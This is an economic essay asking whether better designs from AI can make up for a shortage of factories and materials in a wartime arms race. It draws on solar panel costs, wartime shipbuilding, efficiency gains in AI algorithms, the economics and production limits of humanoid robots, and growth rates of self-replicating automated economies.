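A fivefold gain would more than close the gap between A's ten plants and B's forty. But that gain took 32 years, and better design explains only a small part of the industry's growth. The typical plant grew from making 1 megawatt of panels a year to making 1,000. More powerful panels account for a factor of five, and the remaining factor of 195 came from making more panels.

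Kavlak and colleagues also worked out why panels became cheaper, from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012. They divided the cost into three parts: silicon, other materials, and expenses that depend on plant size, such as labour and equipment. To find how much one variable changed a part, they multiplied the part's average size by the logarithm of the ratio between the variable's old and new values. For example, the cost of silicon fell from $10.88 per watt to $0.56 between 1980 and 2001, and its average by their method was $3.48. The price of silicon fell from $126 to $36 a kilogram, which saved 3.48 × ln(126/36), or about $4.40 per watt. Nearly all of the remaining $5.90 reduction came from using less silicon per watt.

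This separation matters for A because, if its supply of a material is fixed, a design that uses less of it lets A produce more, but a lower price does not.

Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59 percent of the fall in cost over the whole period to research and development, 22 percent to economies of scale from larger plants, and 7 percent to learning by doing (small improvements from routine production). Larger plants accounted for 8 percent of the fall before 2001 and 36 percent afterwards. These shares depend on judgement, because the researchers had to decide which improvements came from laboratories and which from the factory floor.

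Research and factory building also helped each other. Cutting thinner wafers depended partly on wire saws, so manufacturers needed new machines to save this material. Growing sales encouraged companies to do more research. A country with excellent AI and no new equipment would probably have achieved only some of these savings.

As panels used less silicon, other materials made up more of their cost. Silicon's share fell from 37 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2012, while the share of other materials, such as glass and metal pastes, rose from 32 to 51 percent. Some of the improvements were also close to their limits. Since 95 percent of production already passed inspection, perfect quality control could add only about 5 percent to output. Eliminating silicon waste would allow the same amount of silicon to make 2.2 times as many wafers, but any further savings would require even thinner wafers.

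The power produced per gram of silicon rose by an average of about 9 percent a year. At that pace, A would get only about 18 percent more out of a scarce material over a two-year war. AI might find new designs much faster, but A would still have to test them and install any new machines they required.

### Wartime shipyards and aircraft plants

Between 1941 and 1945, the United States had to redesign production in months rather than decades. In four years, sixteen shipyards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, which were welded cargo ships of a standard design. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) describes how workers did much of the construction away from the berths where they assembled and launched the hulls. If a hull occupies a berth for half as long, the berth can launch twice as many ships, but the work moved off the berth needs space, cranes and welding equipment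 elsewhere in the yard.

Output per worker rose rapidly, and economists long cited the Liberty ship as a classic example of learning by doing. If they were right, experience substituted for a good deal of physical capital. Thompson checked this explanation against records of investment and ship quality in the US National Archives. In the 2001 version of the study, accounting for these investments considerably changes the estimated rate of learning.

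A 1997 draft by Thompson attributes virtually all of the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to a combination of more capital per worker, lower quality, new production methods and fuller use of capacity. Only some of these changes would help a country like A that can't get more equipment. New methods might help, but A lacks the equipment to increase capital per worker.

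The drop in quality also matters. Some Liberty ships developed fractures serious enough to endanger their crews. If a redesign raised A's missile output by 20 percent but made a tenth of the missiles useless, the number of working missiles would rise by only 8 percent.

The evidence from aircraft plants is more favourable to A. Earlier studies found that plants became more productive as they built more aircraft, but Ilzetzki (2023), in a summary of *Learning By Necessity*, notes that most of these studies did not establish cause and effect. Productive plants may have won more orders. The published paper (2024) avoids this problem by using changes in military strategy. When the armed forces needed more of one type of aircraft, orders rose at the plants that made it, for reasons unrelated to how well those plants were run.

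Ilzetzki measured productivity in aircraft rather than dollars, so higher prices can't explain the gains. Productivity rose mainly in plants that were short of capacity. They improved their production methods, gave work to outside suppliers and reduced absenteeism. According to slides from 2021, plants with spare capacity used more of it instead.

This suggests that people look hardest for ways around a machine shortage when they are facing one. A's managers would have a strong reason to adopt whatever their AI suggested. But outside suppliers need machines too, so outsourcing helps a country only if some of its factories have spare capacity.

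In the early results in the slides, productivity rose by 0.2 percent for each 1 percent increase in demand. If that ratio also holds for large increases, a doubling of orders would make a plant about 15 percent more productive, and a quadrupling would make it about 32 percent more productive. The rest of the extra aircraft would have to come from more workers, machines and materials. A would need a 300 percent productivity gain to match B's forty plants with its ten.

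### AI models that need fewer chips

The fastest savings on record are in AI itself, where better methods reduce the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that this number falls about sixfold a year.

They combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then looked at families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training method. Within a family, ability rises by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computation. Among leading models, better methods raised ability by 0.297 points a year beyond what extra computation explains. At the Llama rate, matching a year of that gain would take about 6 times as much training computation, since 0.297 / 0.168 is 1.77 and e^1.77 is about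 6.

At that rate, a country with a quarter of its rival's computing power and equally good methods could match the rival's current model about nine months later. The rival would also have improved its model by then. Leading models gained 0.55 points a year in total, so a country that kept its computation constant would progress at only a little more than half their speed.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results ranged from no saving to a fiftyfold saving a year, depending on which Llama family they used. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Across that range, the country with a quarter of the computing power would be between four months and two years behind.

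Estimates also differ because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds savings of 16- to 60-fold a year for models that match abilities other models have already reached. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold when training data and model size stay the same.

Using a trained AI model has also become much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has been falling five- to tenfold a year. That decline reflects better hardware and economic forces as well as better algorithms, so a country that can't buy new chips wouldn't get all of it.

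### Whether the savings needed large computers

If the best methods worked only on huge computers, a country short of chips would benefit less from them. To test whether the methods depend on scale, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold saving in computing power between 2012 and 2023, but on small models Gundlach and colleagues could account for a saving of less than a hundredfold.

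Much of the missing saving seems to appear only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less computation than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the computation typical of notable models in 2023 gives a total saving of about 3,360-fold, or nearly twelve doublings. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for more than ten of those doublings.

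This also makes past progress a poor guide to what A could still gain. A series of ever larger models, all using the same newer type of transformer, would appear to become 63 percent more efficient every year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models would stay twice as efficient, with no improvement from year to year. If A already uses transformers, it has already made the savings in computation that came from switching to them.

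But the estimate for 2023 assumes the trend holds for models that need more than ten thousand times as much computation as those in the experiments. The study also leaves out most of the recent work on data and on later stages of training. Ho argues that better data may explain most of the savings. Some of those savings still depend on large computers. In distillation, for example, a smaller model learns from a larger one, which has to be trained first. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model, BERT, with 3 percent of the training computation.

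More recent evidence suggests that AI can improve a lot without larger training runs. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). He said that much of the recent growth in ability came from better algorithms and not just from more computation, but also called computation an important foundation of AI research.

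Researchers disagree about how much computation it takes to develop better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer trained all the models in their original paper on machines with eight older chips. Barnett counted only the computation used in published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. That computation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year.

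*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) divides innovations by whether they help when computation is scarce. Several do, including FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of a transformer's main calculations. The transformer itself, however, needs large amounts of computation to show its full advantage. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a member of the same team, concludes that the largest advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate. This is compatible with Barnett's result if a small computer is often enough to try out an idea, but measuring how much the idea helps requires a large one.

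*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. Ten times as much research labour on the same chips would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, and ten times as much labour and computation would make it ten times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, and the measured elasticities between researchers and computation vary too much to confirm them.

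A shortage of chips would therefore slow A's research but probably not stop it. Barnett expects chip export restrictions to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because they already have enough hardware for most of the experiments. Savings from better algorithms are also easier to use than those in solar panels or ships, because a new algorithm can run on existing chips the day it is ready, while a new rocket motor may need new moulds, tools and safety tests.

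### Known designs that waited for materials and plants

The Soviet atomic program shows how little a finished design may help without the materials and plants to build it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it in June 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, more than four years later. The United States, with no design to copy, had taken about three years from the start of its large-scale program in 1942 to its first test.

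Soviet scientists spent part of those four years checking what the spies had told them. But the country also had very little uranium at first and had to build an entire industry to process it. Its first reactor for producing bomb material didn't start until June 1948. Espionage probably saved the scientists from some mistakes, but it couldn't supply the ore or the plants. The war had also devastated the country, so missing physical capital doesn't explain the whole delay.

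Solar manufacturers ran into a similar problem in peacetime. For years, their designs made do with a more easily available material, silicon that chipmakers had rejected as not pure enough. Around 2006, their demand for purified silicon overtook the chip industry's. Silicon was scarce from 2005 to 2008, and its price surged.

Manufacturers already knew how to make solar panels and were steadily using less silicon, but between 2001 and 2012 the power they got from each gram rose by only about 10 percent a year. Better design postponed the need for new plants but did not remove it. Kavlak and colleagues describe how silicon producers responded to a silicon shortage by rapidly adding capacity.

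### Why total use often rises

When a design needs less of a material, total use of that material often rises because the product becomes cheaper and more people buy it. Economists call this increase in demand the rebound effect. Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas studied it across many materials and products and found that savings per unit seldom reduced total use.

Suppose steel makes up 40 percent of the cost of a machine, and a new design halves the steel in it. The machine becomes 20 percent cheaper if its maker passes on the whole saving. If total spending on these machines stays the same, customers buy 25 percent more of them, and total steel use falls by 37.5 percent. Sales would have to double to cancel out the steel saving. That much growth is more likely if the product also improves in other ways, or if incomes grow and governments subsidize it.

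All of this happened with solar panels. The silicon needed per watt fell fifteenfold, but solar panels' share of the world's purified silicon rose from less than a fifth before 2000 to about 90 percent by 2012. AI developers have done much the same, using efficiency gains to build more capable models. They needed several times less computation each year to reach a given ability, yet the computation they used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, according to figures cited by Gundlach and colleagues.

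A wants to make as many missiles as it can from a fixed supply of a scarce metal. If it halves the amount of metal in each missile and makes twice as many, it uses as much metal as before, as it intended. This rebound would be a problem for a government that wants to reduce mining or energy use, but it would hurt A only if other buyers wanted the same metal. For example, if the new design also made civilian goods cheaper, their makers might bid for more of the metal, and A might have to ration it.

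A greater danger for A is that B copies the design. In the earlier example, halving all physical requirements raised A's output to 3.33, compared with B's 2.67. If B made the same change, its output would rise to 3.2 and A's lead would almost disappear. A redesign is therefore worth most to A while it stays secret, or if it saves an input that A lacks and B has in plenty, because B would then gain little from copying it.

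## How AI turns thinking into physical work: guided workers and robots

Even the best missile design needs someone or something to cast the propellant and wire the guidance unit. AI can help by instructing workers or controlling robots. A country like A already has workers whom AI could guide, but robots are physical capital, which it has to make or buy.

### Guided workers

Forethought describes a scheme in which manual workers wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI watches and advises them as they work. It might warn a technician through an earpiece when they are about to skip a seal. With recordings of hundreds of technicians, it could find the quickest reliable way to do each job and change the procedure for everyone. It could also track a whole site and send idle workers to wherever parts are piling up. This needs better AI but hardly any new machinery,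 so Forethought expects it to come before robots that can replace manual workers. How fast it spreads would depend on regulation and how readily people adapt.

Forethought estimates a tenfold gain in physical output by multiplying three guesses. The first is that individual workers become about twice as productive, because studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second is that firms become about three times as productive by matching the best-run firms. The third is that the manual workforce doubles as office workers join it. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

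The threefold gain from better-run firms is the hardest to accept. Binder's figures for US plants imply that better management would add only about 17 percent. Replacing 3 with 1.17 lowers the total from 12 to 4.7. Even the lower total may include some gains twice, since the best firms are probably more productive partly because they hire the best workers.

In A's missile plants, the gain would also depend on how long each job waits for a machine or a chemical process. Suppose each rocket motor occupies a station for ten hours, with technicians working on it for six and the propellant curing for four. Guidance that doubled the technicians' speed would cut the total to seven hours, so the station would make 43 percent more motors. If the technicians became ten times as fast, it would make 2.2 times as many as it did originally. Even if their work took no time, the four hours of curing would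 limit output to 2.5 times the original.

Most of the evidence on AI assistance comes from office work. Kording and Marinescu cite studies that found productivity gains of 15 to 56 percent from generative AI in jobs such as writing, programming and customer service. They also cite usage data showing that Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot are less used and less applicable in physical occupations such as transport and food preparation. A programmer can hand a whole task to AI, but a technician guided by AI still has to do the work by hand. Guidance can remove hesitation, mistakes and rework, but it does little to speed up a technician who is already practised at the task.

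The Soviet experts in China's steel plants provided this kind of guidance, and an AI that continuously advised every worker might do better. It would probably help most in a newly converted plant, where few people know the job, and least where a crew has built the same motor for ten years.

### How a robot does a job

Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they could not see, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. If a part arrived a few centimetres out of place, the arm would still reach to where the part should have been.

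Newer robots use cameras and an AI model. To train the model, people operate the robot by remote control while it records its camera images and joint movements. The model learns from these recordings which movements to make in each situation, and a language model can decide what to do next. Binder notes that such systems can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

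The commands then go to motors in the joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so most joints also need a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force. A humanoid (a robot with roughly human shape) has 20 to 40 of them, according to the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Hands vary the most. A simple gripper opens and closes, while the current version of Tesla's Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand.

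A mobile robot also has to carry its own power. Suppose it draws one kilowatt and has a two-kilowatt-hour battery that takes an hour to recharge. It can then work two hours out of every three, or 16 hours a day. Swapping batteries would recover most of the lost time, and a robot that stays at one station can plug in. Repairs and adjustments take up more hours.

A robot's speed matters as much as its running time. A robot that runs for 16 hours a day at 30 percent of a person's speed does as much work as a person does in 4.8 hours, which is less than one ordinary shift.

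### When a robot pays for itself

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour that costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of round-the-clock work. Forethought estimates that a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in about five months if it worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average worker.

Both calculations describe robots that work at least as well as people, but today's robots are much slower. A Chinese company that makes humanoids for garment factories puts their efficiency at 20 to 30 percent of a human worker's, according to 潮新闻's news report *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). At a trade fair in May, the company's prototype took ten seconds just to bring a piece of cloth to the table.

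The table starts from Binder's numbers, and each row adds a less favourable assumption. The speed is the highest in the garment robot's range, and the other values are guesses.

| Assumption added | Saving per year | Time to repay $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's case: 8,760 hours at human speed | $262,800 | 6 weeks |
| The robot runs 60 percent of the time | $157,700 | 10 weeks |
| It works at 30 percent of human speed | $47,300 | 33 weeks |
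| Maintenance costs 20 percent of its price a year | $41,300 | 38 weeks |
| One person at $30 an hour watches every ten robots | $25,500 | 61 weeks |

In the last case, a robot that lasts three years saves about $76,600, two and a half times its price. Binder's conclusion that robots would be worth buying therefore holds even if the yearly saving is a tenth as large. Citigroup estimates that industrial robots of this kind can pay for themselves in as little as 36 weeks, which is within the table's range. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) cites that estimate along with Morgan Stanley's estimate that a humanoid currently costs about $200,000.

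On the assumptions in the last row, a robot that lasts three years must cost less than about $59,000 to pay for itself. A $200,000 robot would not even cover its maintenance and supervision. Three robots working at 30 percent of a person's speed do slightly less work than one person, so even cheap robots save nothing if someone has to watch them all the time.

A country at war that has run out of workers might buy robots even if they never repay their price. Robots would help A most if its plants stood idle at night for lack of staff. They could then double the hours its presses and mixers run, and A would get more missiles from the same ten plants. If the machines already run day and night, as in the opening example, robots free workers for other jobs but add few missiles.

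### Robots at work in 2026

Most factory robots are still arms rather than humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports that factories installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024. The table shows the six largest markets.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
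|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | Almost 10,500 | +15% |

China therefore installed about nine times as many robots as the United States. Its metal and machinery industry, which resembles weapons production more closely than most, installed 78,700 of them, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That is twice as many as all US industries combined. China already had about two million robots in its factories in 2024, around 4.5 times as many as Japan, which had the second most, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

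Humanoids are far fewer, but their numbers are growing much faster. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 16,000 that Denain and Rivière estimate for 2025.

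These counts are rough. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids and Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) contrasts these figures with a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a count above 40,000 from another Chinese industry body. Such bodies have an interest in high numbers, and counters may also disagree about which machines are humanoids.

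Few of these robots do factory work. According to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026), more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research, education and the collection of training data. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics, about 4,000 robots between them. Shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

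The largest humanoid makers are Chinese. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half and Unitree more than 7,000, together almost three quarters of the market. Unitree's child-sized G1 costs about $13,500, but much of the demand for it comes from researchers and educators. Unitree's financial report shows a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), so at least one robot maker can sell at low prices without losing money.

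Industrial orders are growing too. UBTech, which sells mostly to car and electronics makers, has raised its 2026 forecast for its Walker S factory humanoids to 5,000, up from an earlier range of 2,000 to 3,000. 潮新闻 reported in June that the carmaker BYD planned to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids to work in its factories this year. By Counterpoint's count, that would be several times as many as the whole manufacturing sector received in the first half of the year.

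The performance of humanoid robots is harder to establish than their sales. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that carmakers' humanoids are in factories but remain slower than people. A reporter for 潮新闻 visited a plant run by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr and found that its humanoids had gone back to the laboratory for retuning. The reporter had repeatedly asked manufacturers to show their robots at work, and they usually refused for the same reason.

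The American company Figure has published a success rate, though for housework. Its robots were tested on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they succeeded in 56 percent of trials. At that rate, a robot would complete five tasks in a row about 6 percent of the time if failures were independent. Factories are more orderly than homes, but they also require a much lower failure rate.

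### How fast humanoid production could grow

Denain and Rivière ask how many robots the world could make if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume this happens at the end of 2027 and that demand for robots is then almost unlimited. In their scenario, human engineers and managers run the expansion, and robots do not yet help much in building more robots.

The first estimate of humanoid robot production is based on earlier surges in demand for other products. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the cases judged most comparable, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar acceleration for humanoids would bring production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

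They then check whether the factories and parts would exist. With unlimited funding, a new robot factory takes about six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant takes six to ten months. Most of 2028 would therefore go into building capacity, leaving only about two years for high-volume production.

Making ten million humanoids a year would take around ten million square metres of factory, judging by the plant that UBTech opened in Liuzhou in September 2026. That plant covers about 14,000 square metres and aims to make more than 10,000 walking and wheeled robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Reaching ten million would take up to a thousand such plants running at planned capacity.

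For each part, Denain and Rivière divide the world's current yearly output by the number that one humanoid needs. For example, suppliers make about three million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 robots at the six per robot used in their calculation. The table gives the results for the scarcest parts.

| Component | What it does | Humanoids per year from today's supply |
|---|---|---|
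| Planetary reducers | Gear down the motors in load-bearing joints such as the thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Do the same in joints such as the elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | Do the same in tight spaces such as the wrists | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | Measure the turning force at a joint | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure the position of a joint | 1,250,000 |
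| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a straight push | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | Move the joints | 4,545,000 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that robot makers get the world's entire supply. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that even a large rise in robot production would hardly affect their supply.

Reducers therefore run out first, when humanoid shipments reach about eight times their rate in the third quarter of 2026. If shipments keep doubling every six or seven months, they would reach that limit in the spring of 2028 unless suppliers expand. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand, because reducers need micrometre tolerances but not the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chipmaking, and Chinese suppliers are investing aggressively. They think a demand shock could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million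 humanoids a year.

They call 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Forecasts that assume no such shock are much lower. Morgan Stanley expects 13 million humanoids in service worldwide in 2035, after nine more years of production.

The design of the hands could change these numbers. If most makers built hands as complex as Tesla's, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers, and today's supply would be enough for fewer than 170,000 robots. Simple grippers avoid the problem. Denain and Rivière point out that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with them, so better control can reduce the number of scarce parts a robot needs.

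Motors also contain strong magnets, which need small amounts of heavy rare earths such as dysprosium to work at high temperatures. Hardly anyone outside China's sphere of influence produces these elements. The total supply is less of a worry, because electric cars already use as much heavy rare earth each year as 26 million humanoids would, according to Policy Gradients' *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*. For a country in A's position, the danger is that an unfriendly supplier stops selling, which could leave A unable to build robot joints however good its software is.

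### Whether control or hardware limits robots

"Hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation," Binder writes. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery through machines. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a human mind can do skilled work through such crude equipment, then the bottleneck is the intelligence that controls the robot.

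Recent experience supports much of this. Training Figure's AI model on the company's recordings of human behaviour was enough on its own to raise the share of household trials its robots completed from 9 percent to 56 percent. Industry executives in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) say that humanoid robots struggle with tasks that call for intuition or depart from routine. Even driving a screw is difficult, because the robot has to align the threads, which an experienced mechanic does by feel, and cope with the occasional nut that is slightly the wrong size.

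But Binder's older examples show only that crude machines can do skilled work, not that they can do it quickly. As Binder says, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. Manipulators for radioactive material, for example, did not need to keep up with an assembly line. The garment robots also have to swap hands between operations, which suggests that their hardware is not yet as versatile as a human hand. Their maker hopes that better AI will eventually let one pair of hands do everything.

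Timing the robot while a skilled person operates it remotely could separate the two explanations. If the robot reaches 90 percent of normal human speed under a person's control but only 30 percent under AI control, better AI could make it three times as fast. If it reaches only 40 percent under a person's control, its motors, hands or sensors probably limit its speed, and an AI as good as that operator could make it only a third faster. The test would somewhat understate what the hardware can do, because the operator's view is delayed and limited.

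Kording and Marinescu focus on the cost of robots rather than their dexterity. AI prices halve about every six months, while the average price of an industrial robot has halved about every 13 years, falling from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, adjusted for inflation. The decline has also been slowing. Morgan Stanley forecasts that the price of a humanoid robot will fall from about $200,000 now to $50,000 by 2050, which implies a similar halving time.

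The prices of newer kinds of robot have fallen much faster than those of industrial arms. Chinese makers of four-legged robots have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent, and their cheapest models cost about $1,600. Kording and Marinescu suggest an explanation for the slower fall in the price of arms. They say robot prices tend to follow a power law, falling by a similar percentage each time total production doubles. Yearly production of arms now takes about eight years to double, so their costs have fallen slowly. Humanoid production has been doubling about every six months.

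Forethought cites an estimate that, across the whole economy, costs halve with every three doublings of production. Makers have shipped roughly 55,000 humanoids since the start of 2025. Reaching ten million would take seven and a half doublings, and at that rate a robot that costs $100,000 today would cost about $18,000. This is only an illustration, because nobody has enough data to know the rate for humanoids, and the cost of metal, magnets and motors limits how far the price can fall.

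Binder's view and Kording and Marinescu's could both be right. Robot prices can fall slowly, as Kording and Marinescu expect, and robots can still be worth buying, because buyers weigh a robot's price against the work it does. On the assumptions in the last row of the payback table, a $200,000 robot would repay its price within three years if it worked at about 78 percent of human speed instead of 30 percent. Better control could therefore shorten the payback period as much as a large price cut would, provided that the hardware can move that fast.

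Better control would also get more work from scarce parts. Today's supply of reducers is enough for 500,000 robots. If they run 60 percent of the time, they could do the work of about 400,000 full-time people at 30 percent of human speed, or 1.3 million at full human speed. A country with excellent AI could therefore get about three times as much work from the same robots. Once the robots reached the limits of their motors and hands, the country would need more or better robots to get more work done.

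## How fast factories could copy themselves

Once robots can do factory work, robots and machines can together make more of both, so a shortage of factories may not last. If σ is low, A's AI can't get much more out of ten plants, but it could still help A own twenty a year later. How much the shortage hurts A therefore depends on how fast an automated economy can copy its own equipment.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum self-reproduction rate, or Von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest steady growth possible for an economy that reinvests everything it makes.

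### An economy with two industries

Suppose an automated economy consists only of machine builders and steel mills that use the same kind of machine. In a year, one machine can either build one new machine using 10 tonnes of steel or make 30 tonnes of steel in a mill. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

With 100 machines, the best split uses 75 to build more machines and 25 to make steel. The 75 need 750 tonnes of steel a year, which is what the other 25 produce. The economy builds 75 new machines a year and ten wear out, so the stock grows by 65 a year for every 100 in use. New machines start work at once and help build others, so the economy doubles in ln(2)/0.65 years, or about 13 months.

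The same answer comes from two equations. If the economy builds x₁ machines and makes x₂ tonnes of steel a year, then:

x₂ = 10x₁

x₁ = (g + 0.1) × (x₁ + x₂/30)

The last bracket is the number of machines in use. The economy must replace a tenth of these machines and increase their number by a fraction g. Substituting the first equation into the second gives g + 0.1 = 0.75, so g = 0.65.

For hundreds of industries, the calculation becomes x = Ux + Rx + gEx, where x lists each industry's yearly output. For each unit of that output, U gives the materials and energy an industry uses up, R the replacements for its worn equipment, and E the equipment it needs. A computer then finds the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, g.

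In the two-industry economy, extra steel can't make up for missing machines, so σ is zero. The economy still doubles every 13 months because it makes more of every input at the same time.

The growth rate depends heavily on how much the economy reinvests. Suppose it makes consumer goods and weapons of equal cost in place of four-fifths of the new machines it could build. It then builds 15 machines a year for every 100 in use. Ten of those replace worn-out machines, so growth falls to 5 percent a year. If it gives up only half of the new machines, it grows by 27.5 percent a year.

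### Estimates for a real economy

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) does this calculation for 398 US industries, using the 2017 input-output tables and records of how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out. It assumes that robots and computing replace all workers and that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 mix of inputs. Each row of the table adds a cost to those included in the row above.

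| Growth rate per year | Plants run as today | Staffed day and night | Every hour, no stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy become costlier | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction takes time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots can repair machines faster than people but equipment still has to cool. With full reinvestment, it would double every 9 to 14 months. Tables for other advanced economies give similar rates.

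The bottom row, a doubling every 1.2 to 2.2 years, comes from a standard model of how people weigh consumption today against consumption later. It still implies that the economy reinvests more than half of its possible growth. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, so a two-year doubling would require much more saving than the United States does today.

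Binder expects saving to rise because an automated economy could staff any number of new factories. Rivalry between countries would also encourage saving. If two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years.

Machinery makes up 17.1 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with 1.1 percent in the American one. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Robots make up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year. That is a bigger slowdown than Binder's later essay suggests, but the economy would still double in 18 months.

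### Why delays cost more in a fast economy

A factory uses up steel and machine time long before it produces anything. Suppose an economy's equipment would grow at a rate k if new machines started work immediately, but they actually start L years after the economy commits resources to them. The machines that start today then reflect the size of the economy L years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate is therefore:

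g = k × e^(−gL)

Because g appears on both sides of the equation, the simplest way to solve it is to try values until the sides match. The table shows the result for k = 0.8.

| Delay L | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months |

Growth continues even with a two-year delay, but other improvements become less valuable. Doubling k doubles the growth rate when there is no delay, but with a two-year delay, doubling k from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth only from 0.38 to 0.54. If A's AI finds recipes that need half the machinery, A must also be able to build quickly to get the full benefit.

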